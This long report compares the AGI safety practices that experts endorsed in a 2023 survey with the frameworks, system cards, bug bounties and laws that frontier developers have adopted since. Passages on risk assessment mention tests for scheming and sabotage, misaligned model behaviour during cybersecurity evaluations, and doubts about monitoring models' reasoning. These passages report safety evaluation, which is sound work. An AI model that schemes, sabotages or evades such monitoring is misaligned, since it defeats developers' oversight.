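# Safety practices experts endorsed in 2023 and what frontier AI developers adopted

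## What did specialists endorse in 2023, and what have developers signed since?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and some researchers fear that later models could escape their developers' control. In early 2023, a few companies had tried precautions of their own and governments had begun to ask questions, but there was no agreed list of best practices for dealing with these risks.

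The Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research organisation, surveyed 51 specialists to find out which precautions they already supported. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that a majority agreed with 49 of 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Developers have since signed several sets of voluntary commitments, and legislators have written some of the same practices into law. The 2023 answers therefore offer a benchmark for later conduct, though a rough one, mostly because of the wording of the statements and the choice of respondents.

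### The 2023 survey

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Most of the statements began "AGI labs should", meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Schuett and colleagues defined this as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They counted Microsoft and Meta as labs alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because the two did similar research.

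Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people answered each optional one. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. The results therefore reflect the quick reactions of well-informed people more than their considered policy advice.

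Agreement is the share of people answering a statement who somewhat or strongly agreed with it, counting "I don't know" answers in the denominator. The mean score, a second measure of support, leaves those answers out. Across the 50 statements, agreement averaged 85.2%, disagreement 4.6% and the mean score 1.39.

Five practices had the highest mean scores, each with 98% agreement:

- assessing a model's risks before deploying it;
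- dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm;
- third-party model audits, in which a body independent of the developer examines the model;
- safety restrictions on who can use a model and how;
- external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour.

Each 98% figure represents 50 of 51 respondents. The remaining respondent strongly disagreed with red teaming and somewhat disagreed with audits; nobody disagreed with the other three practices. Monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it also reached 98%, with slightly lower mean scores.

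The following twelve practices show how far support ranged, in the figures that Schuett and colleagues reported.

| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | "I don't know" | Mean score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.88 | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
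| Reporting safety incidents | 96.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.72 | 51 |
| Pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 1.61 | 51 |
| Information security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.40 | 51 |
| Publishing results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 1.43 | 37 |
| Not open-sourcing powerful models unless demonstrably safe | 84.3% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 1.25 | 51 |
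| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 77.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.97 | 36 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Adopting an enterprise risk management framework | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 | 51 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 | 38 |

Twenty of the 50 practices had more than 90% agreement, 25 had between 72% and 90%, and five had less than 60%. The differences at the top are too small to mean much, since one person's answer moves a percentage by two to three points. The five statements with the lowest mean scores are more informative. Four would have a developer tell or show something to outsiders before release (other labs, researchers from those labs, people the model might harm, or a government). The fifth would forbid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one, and it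 drew the most disagreement of any statement, at 16.2%.

Low agreement did not always mean opposition. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk, and the authors suspected that many of them did not recognise the term. Of the 38 people who gave a view, 76% agreed. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority agreement. Even excluding the "I don't know" answers, exactly half of the remaining 32 people agreed, and 11 were neutral.

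### Where the statements came from

The practices came from four sources: individual labs' existing practices, labs' announced plans, proposals in the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. Pre-deployment risk assessment and dangerous capability evaluations were already in use at individual labs. Third-party model audits came from a plan OpenAI had announced earlier that year. Incident reporting and audits of a company's governance came from the literature.

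The leading labs already followed some of the practices on the list, and Schuett and colleagues recorded what they could find in public about each practice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on dangerous capability evaluations. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test the model for risky behaviour such as long-horizon planning. All three companies used red teams, but only OpenAI seemed to have a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. No lab appeared to have a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk or an internal audit team, and the researchers found no public information on emergency response plans or on risk assessments made before training.

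That starting point matters for later comparisons because a developer that runs red teams in 2026 may only be continuing an earlier practice, whereas having a chief risk officer would be a change.

### Who answered

Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and other nonprofits). None chose government. Respondents could choose more than one sector, and they made 57 choices in total. The paper's figure of 43.9% for lab staff is a share of those choices. Lab staff made up 49% of respondents, so about half of the specialists judging what labs should do worked at one. They were, if anything, more supportive of the practices than the other respondents.

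Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft. The other names include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, RAND's Jason Matheny and the philosopher Toby Ord. The remaining 18 respondents are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can tell how evenly the labs were represented.

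### How much the agreement can bear

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their sample. They chose people for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and the invitation list probably leaned towards experts they already knew. Those with a particular interest may also have been more likely to reply. Few people in the sample came from fields such as aviation safety or nuclear engineering, which have long experience of managing catastrophic risk.

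The statements' vague wording is a larger problem. For example, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" leaves open who audits, with what access, for how long, and what happens if the auditor objects. A company could claim to meet it by letting one outside firm query a model for a few days or by opening its internal records for months. The authors suspected that this abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", arguing that others could take practices with broad support and work out the details.

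This is a fair defence of the survey as a first step towards standards. The defence is weaker when the survey is used to judge whether a company has done what the specialists wanted, because they may have had quite different things in mind.

The statements also did not include dates. The authors noted that some respondents may have meant that labs should act at once, and others that they should act within three to five years or as AGI came near. A developer that had not isolated its most dangerous models by 2026 might therefore have disappointed only some of the people who endorsed that practice. The authors did not ask respondents for their reasons, so a "somewhat agree" could reflect doubt about a practice's value, feasibility or phrasing.

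Outside reviewers later raised the same points. The Unjournal (2025), an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to assess the paper, and both rated it highly. The first evaluator warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded people were probably over-represented and that abstract agreement is a poor guide to implementation. The survey's statements did not mention any trade-offs, and this evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits if these significantly delayed product releases (reproduced in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*).

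The second evaluator, whose review The Unjournal published with a note of a minor conflict of interest, thought the method was circular because the authors took statements from lab practice and then asked lab staff whether they agreed. This criticism has some merit, but it does not explain all the results. Agreement reached 96.1% for emergency response plans and 94.1% for risk assessments before training, though the authors had found no public sign of either at any lab.

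The evaluators also questioned the paper's conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management, because a survey of opinion cannot establish what companies lack. The paper's evidence for that conclusion came from a search of public statements, which could miss anything a company did not disclose.

These criticisms cast more doubt on the absolute percentages than on the broad ranking of practices. Safety-minded people will tend to agree with nearly everything when asked about principles with no trade-offs or deadlines attached. That tendency makes it harder to explain the gap between 98% support for audits and 42% for notifying competitors, because the same kind of people answered both questions under the same conditions.

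### Two documents that were not on the list

Much of what developers have promised since 2023 appears in two kinds of document, and neither was among the 50 statements.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It must also explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. The survey statement on pausing did not define "sufficiently dangerous", and the Seoul text leaves the definition to each company, with input from governments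 where appropriate.

Some frameworks are older than the Seoul promise. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023 and the latest from 2026. Because frameworks can change this often, any statement about what a company has promised needs a date. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated their frameworks. It faults the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

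A system card is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards, whereas the framework states what the company intends to do with its models in general. OpenAI had already issued a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and one respondent to the 2023 survey proposed system cards as a missing practice. Two months after the survey, seven companies agreed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

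### Commitments and laws since the survey

The White House text and the survey both cover outside testing, information sharing and security. The White House text includes protection for unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Unlike the survey, the White House text also contains a promise to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. It does not mention chief risk officers, board committees or internal audit.

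The five developers have not all signed the same things. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made the White House commitments, but xAI did not. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all five among the Seoul signatories. They also differed on the European Union's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that Meta had announced it would not sign.

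California then made the two documents compulsory for the most advanced developers. The state's SB 53 requires public transparency reports and a "frontier AI framework", which must also cover a company's internal use of its models. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the transparency reports cover a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and safeguards. System cards contain similar information. The law also protects whistleblowers, another practice that a respondent had named as missing in 2023.

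In order of date:

- 21 July 2023: seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 27 October 2023: the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offered developers a non-binding menu of nine processes, six of which many leading companies had promised in July.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and more had joined by February 2025.
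- 10 July 2025: the EU's code of practice appeared, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.
- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 took effect, after what Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the veto of a stricter bill in 2024.
- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), with effect from the start of 2027.
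- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect, with registration of large developers already open, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

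## How can adoption be scored?

A signed commitment shows what a company has promised, and a law shows what it must do, but neither shows what it does. In the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), independent experts noted that companies' implementation of their safety frameworks can be mixed. A comparison with the 2023 survey therefore has to separate promises, practices that companies report, and practices that outsiders have checked.

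### The scale

The sections that follow give each developer one of four adoption levels for a practice:

- Level 0: there is no public evidence of the practice.
- Level 1: the company states the practice in a published policy.
- Level 2: there is public evidence that the company does it, such as test results in a system card or the published rules of a running programme.
- Level 3: an outsider with access to non-public information has confirmed it.

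The levels rank how well the public can see that a practice exists, not how good the practice is. A company that publishes the result of a weak test therefore scores higher (level 2) than one that keeps an excellent test secret (level 0). Outside confirmation has its own level because level 2 relies mostly on what companies report about themselves.

This report assigns levels to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI throughout. It includes other companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, where there is useful evidence about them. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Google's company-wide programmes count towards its level.

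This report scores adoption at three dates. The first is May 2023, when the survey closed and Schuett and colleagues recorded what they could find about existing practice. Their notes mostly concern OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the starting levels for Meta are less certain. xAI has no level for that date because it did not launch publicly until July 2023. The second date is the end of 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. The third is late 2026, which means the newest evidence available by early December. For some practices, that evidence dates from the middle of the year.

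A developer's silence about a practice counts as "no public evidence", never as "not done". For example, in the 2023 paper, Schuett and colleagues found no public statement that Anthropic monitored its deployed systems, but they strongly suspected that it did. Anthropic would still get a 0 on this scale, meaning there was no public evidence of monitoring.

If the evidence could support either of two levels, the lower one applies. The survey's vague statements need interpreting before they can be scored, so each practice gets one interpretation, used for every company and date. Otherwise a company could appear to improve only because the definition had loosened.

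A separate mark shows when the law requires a practice. A developer that published a safety framework in 2024 did so voluntarily, whereas one that publishes a framework in 2026 may be complying with California law. The mark does not change the adoption level, since a company can neglect a legal duty, but it helps explain why a practice spread.

The levels are judgements made for this reference. Neither the companies nor any outside reviewer has checked them, and a careful reader of the same evidence could sometimes assign a level one higher or lower.

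### What earlier scorecards measured

Several groups have already graded AI companies on safety. None of them used the survey's 50 statements, but their findings supply much of the evidence for the levels.

The earliest of these scorecards appeared around the first AI Safety Summit, in late 2023. On 27 October, the UK government published a menu of frontier AI safety processes, and six companies released their own safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15 researchers, broke the government's text into 42 practices and scored the companies' policies against them. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for "maybe" meeting it and none for not meeting it. At least two people checked every score.

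Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft followed with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy for handling increasingly capable models, and most companies lost points because they had not yet done so. Some losses had more to do with how companies answered. Anthropic did badly on controls over training data because, the reviewers thought, it had taken the government's question to be about user data only. The review was quick, and it scored what companies had written that week.

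In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the White House commitments of 2023, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They used only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. A company scored 0 on an indicator if they found no adequate disclosure.

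The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 yes-or-no judgements. The whole team then settled the rest.

Two scorecards from the end of 2025 dealt only with safety frameworks. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. It recorded whether each element was present and gave no grades. All twelve frameworks included measures to prevent misuse after release, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Only seven included a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

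The nonprofit SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. SaferAI acknowledged that its benchmark was aspirational. It calculated that a company adopting the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would score only 54%.

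The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers the widest range of conduct. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the survey respondent Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

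Some of the institute's indicators are not safety practices in the survey's sense. They include scores on public benchmarks, military uses of AI, endorsement of a statement on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its findings can therefore support a score of level 2 on the adoption scale, but seldom level 3.

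AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was last updated on 15 September 2025, so its scores don't cover 2026. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and recommended the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader of the post asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, a question that applies to every percentage in this area.

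### Why one company scores 83% and 33%

The four graded scorecards with results for most of the five developers compare as follows.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, October 2023 | 82% | 74% | 75% | 48% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% (Google) | 66.7% | – |
| SaferAI, end of 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
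| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Wang and colleagues deliberately set a minimum standard, so OpenAI's fall from 83.3% to 33% does not mean that its practices collapsed in a year. They asked whether a company had disclosed enough to show that it followed a practice at all. A bounty programme of any size earned the point, for example. They also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. Some companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

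SaferAI applied a stricter standard to a narrower body of evidence. It looked for detailed commitments in each company's framework and ignored system cards and research papers. A company could run thorough tests and describe them at length in a system card, but get no credit because its framework did not commit it to running them again.

The benchmarks also differ in origin. Companies had agreed to sign the White House text, so they expected to meet its requirements. SaferAI's criteria came from industries with decades of experience in preventing disasters. OpenAI scored 33%, while existing frameworks could jointly reach 54%. OpenAI's score is therefore about three-fifths of the best current practice, which is less alarming than one third of an ideal.

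The clearest example of how the question affects the score comes from METR and SaferAI, which examined companies' frameworks at about the same time. METR found all nine elements it looked for in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and six in xAI's. SaferAI gave the first four companies between 20% and 34% because it found most of what their frameworks covered too vague.

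The companies' ranking varies less across the four assessments than their percentages do. Anthropic or OpenAI leads each assessment, and xAI is last of the five companies in both assessments that include it. But the ranking can depend on the evidence used. SaferAI placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributed the difference to its focus on written commitments. Meta's framework described more explicitly how harm might occur, and Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording.

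Meta scored 48% in 2023 and 66.7% at the end of 2024, but against two different lists of demands, so these numbers don't form a trend. A single scale applied at three dates avoids that problem, though it is much coarser than 65 weighted criteria.

### Bug bounties on the scale

In the 2023 survey, 94.1% of respondents agreed that labs should have bug bounty programmes. These programmes are convenient for testing the scale because their rules, rewards and application forms are public.

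A bug bounty programme counts if it covers the company's AI systems, whether it pays for flaws in the model, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards, or for security holes in the surrounding software. This is consistent with the 2023 baseline, because Schuett and colleagues credited OpenAI with a programme without distinguishing between the two kinds. They found nothing similar at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and did not discuss Meta's bounties. OpenAI therefore scores 2 for May 2023, and the other three score 0.

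By the end of 2025 all five developers had reached level 2. A year earlier, OpenAI had met both bounty indicators that Wang and colleagues used, but the sixteen companies averaged 34.4% on the bounty commitment and eight scored zero. Google and Meta both started AI bounties in 2023, Anthropic had announced one for its safeguards by August 2024, and xAI was publishing its average payments by May 2025.

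The programmes were still quite different from one another when the Future of Life Institute examined them in mid-2026.

| Developer | May 2023 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 | What the programme pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 2 | Defeating safeguards against harmful biology questions; security flaws | $35,000 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | Defeating GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, from April to June 2026 | $25,000 |
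| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 | 2 | AI vulnerabilities and abuse, including harmful actions by AI agents | $20,000, before a bonus for report quality |
| Meta | 0 | 2 | 2 | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 |
| xAI | – | 2 | 2 | Conventional security flaws only | $20,000 |

Programmes at the same level differ greatly in scope. xAI excludes model behaviour and AI safety from its programme, so a researcher who got its Grok model to explain how to make a weapon would earn nothing. If only flaws in model behaviour counted, xAI would drop to 0 and Meta would be a doubtful case. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks in the summary of its index, but its detailed evidence describes a programme restricted to privacy and security. The table follows the detailed evidence.

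None of the five reaches level 3. Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, which limits what these outsiders can confirm. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's and xAI's programmes, can know about reports and payments. But it provides a service to the companies, and it is doubtful that it counts as an independent check, so the lower level applies. The practice also has no legal mark, because the EU's code of practice mentions bounties only as one example of how a company might monitor a model after release.

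Bug bounties count as widely adopted because all five developers had programmes by the end of 2025. In May 2023, OpenAI was the only developer known to have one. It is less clear whether the survey's respondents would be satisfied, because the wording they endorsed covers both a private contest about biology and an open programme for website flaws.

### Statements that public evidence cannot settle

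Six of the 50 statements get no level because it is hard to describe what a search for evidence of adoption would look for. A 0 would suggest that a search could have found something. Secrecy alone does not exclude a practice. For example, companies disclose little about how they protect model weights, but they publish policies on the subject, and a policy is enough for level 1.

One of the six practices is to use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques, meaning the best available methods for making a model behave as intended. Developers publish a good deal of alignment research, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company applied the best known method to a particular model, and specialists disagree about which methods are best. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted two prominent approaches, studying models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning.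 In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that every company met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", and they suspected that the wording was too broad to separate one company from another.

Another statement is that a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety and alignment rather than on making models more capable. Nobody has defined the fraction, and it is unclear who should count, since an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test for a similar White House promise, to empower trust and safety teams. They looked for a named team with documented resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, failed, though an equally reasonable test could have reversed that result.

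The most awkward omission is internal review of research before publication, which 98% of respondents supported. The best evidence that such reviews work would be papers that a company decided not to publish, which outsiders do not see. A published paper seldom shows whether anyone weighed its possible harms beforehand. A company could describe its review process in a policy, but that would give little evidence of how often the process changed anything. Leaving this statement out removes one of the seven most widely endorsed practices from any later comparison of endorsement with adoption.

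The survey also included a question on whether labs should avoid hype when they release models. People can collect boastful announcements, but to score them they would need to agree on what separates hype from confidence, and that changes as the technology improves. A claim about scientific discovery that would have been hype in 2023 could be accurate for a model in 2026.

Gradual scaling, which means enlarging training runs in small steps, is also hard to score. The statement doesn't specify how large a step may be, and developers rarely publish enough about the computing power used to train successive models for anyone to measure the steps.

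The remaining statement is that before deploying a powerful model, labs should notify the people it might harm. For a general-purpose model, those people could be a profession, a country or nearly everyone. A company might also warn a hospital network or a software supplier privately, and neither would have to disclose it. Respondents seem to have found the idea unclear too, since 22.2% answered "I don't know" and another 16.7% neither agreed nor disagreed.

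## Do developers test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results?

The public record is better for risk assessment than for hype or gradual scaling, because developers publish many of their test results when they release a model. Eight of the survey's statements concern this work. Between 94% and 98% of respondents wanted developers to assess risks before training and before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, and keep evaluating models after deployment. Between 80% and 90% wanted them to repeat the assessment when they update a model, and to publish their risk assessments, their views on the risks of AGI, and an alignment strategy (a company's plan for making its models behave as intended).

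All five developers now publish some test results. Four also publish a judgement about whether the tested model's risks are acceptable. None has clearly published an assessment made before a training run.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four of them. They concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, models that could carry out sabotage, and automated research. For known weapons, the process has four steps:

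1. Anthropic describes a threat model, meaning a way in which the harm could come about. Here, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses a model to make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. It tests how much the model would help. For Claude Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute, experts tried to get assistance with known weapons, and the model attempted long virology tasks and tried to design DNA that would evade screening by the companies that make it. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.
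3. It compares the results with the threshold, which is whether the model could "significantly help" such people obtain and use a weapon. This is a description and not a score, so somebody has to make a judgement.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, Anthropic applies the required safeguards. These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), vetting for users who are exempt from them, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and tighter security.

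Anthropic calls this level CB-1. The next level, CB-2, covers models that could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Perhaps only hundreds of people worldwide have the necessary expertise. The threshold for automated AI research is the closest to a numerical one. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause.

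Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied thresholds to safeguards more tightly. Under one of them, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold, or one that had passed it if the required safeguards were in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the centre that ran the 2023 survey, dates the change to February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

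### Different companies, different thresholds

Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine specified when or how often to run evaluations, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. All five scored developers had thresholds, but xAI's framework lacked the other two elements.

The thresholds measure different things, even for biological weapons. OpenAI compares a model's help to that of the tools available to a novice in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, so help that people could get elsewhere might not count.

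This makes the companies' conclusions hard to compare. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all treated their main models as dangerous enough in biology or chemistry to need special safeguards. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below both its threshold and the lower "alert threshold" that serves as an early warning. Outsiders cannot tell from the published conclusions whether Gemini was less capable in this area or Google had set a higher threshold.

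### From test results to a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's tests of the model covered help with weapons, automated AI research, hacking, influence campaigns and misaligned behaviour, among other things.

The company tested for weapons capabilities by combining exercises run by people with automated tests of tasks such as designing RNA sequences. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also found that the model was well below its human researchers at AI research, and tests by METR also suggested this.

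Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets.

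Anthropic then released the model in two forms. The public received Fable 5.1, which had the same biological safeguards as its predecessor and cybersecurity filters that Anthropic knew would block some harmless requests. Only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Readers can follow much of the reasoning behind these decisions, even if they disagree with them.

xAI published far less about Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute found all the relevant evidence on three pages of the model's card. xAI had tested knowledge of biology and chemistry, hacking skills, deception and sycophancy, but gave no results on automated AI research. It did not assign the model a risk level under its own framework. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on both deception and manipulation, and the institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision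 about release. The documentation for V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was thinner still: the institute found no mention of dangerous capability tests in any of the areas it checked.

### The 2026 grades for risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in July 2026. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed.

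The three highest-graded developers earned their grades by documenting their tests, making serious attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, and arranging for outside testing. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). Google DeepMind's reports were less detailed. Meta had expanded its testing but left out manipulation. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's work.

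A C+ is still a modest grade, and the reviewers complained that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that hardly any obtained independent reviews of their evaluations. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, so they come closer than a written test to measuring the danger.

Developers had run such trials on earlier models. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped specialists plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. With funding and coordination from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, Panoplia Laboratories compared novices who did physical laboratory work with help from models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to novices who had only the internet. Google DeepMind used the early results because written tests are a poor measure of practical laboratory skill.

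### Are the tests good evidence of safety?

Critics first object that the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the company used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind.

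In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the September model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires a model to replace rare experts, not just help a capable team. But many readers would expect a threshold for novel weapons to include a model that gives such a team significant help.

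People can still dispute a numerical threshold when they disagree about what to measure. Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision that the November model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The threshold is a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double that progress.

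Anthropic responds to the charge of vagueness by saying that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to publish an argument for each judgement, and would like third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are good enough. Microsoft similarly says, in a passage that METR quotes, that its thresholds are qualitative to allow flexibility while the science is young. Both companies describe the science reasonably, but their approach means that the company making the product also interprets the test results.

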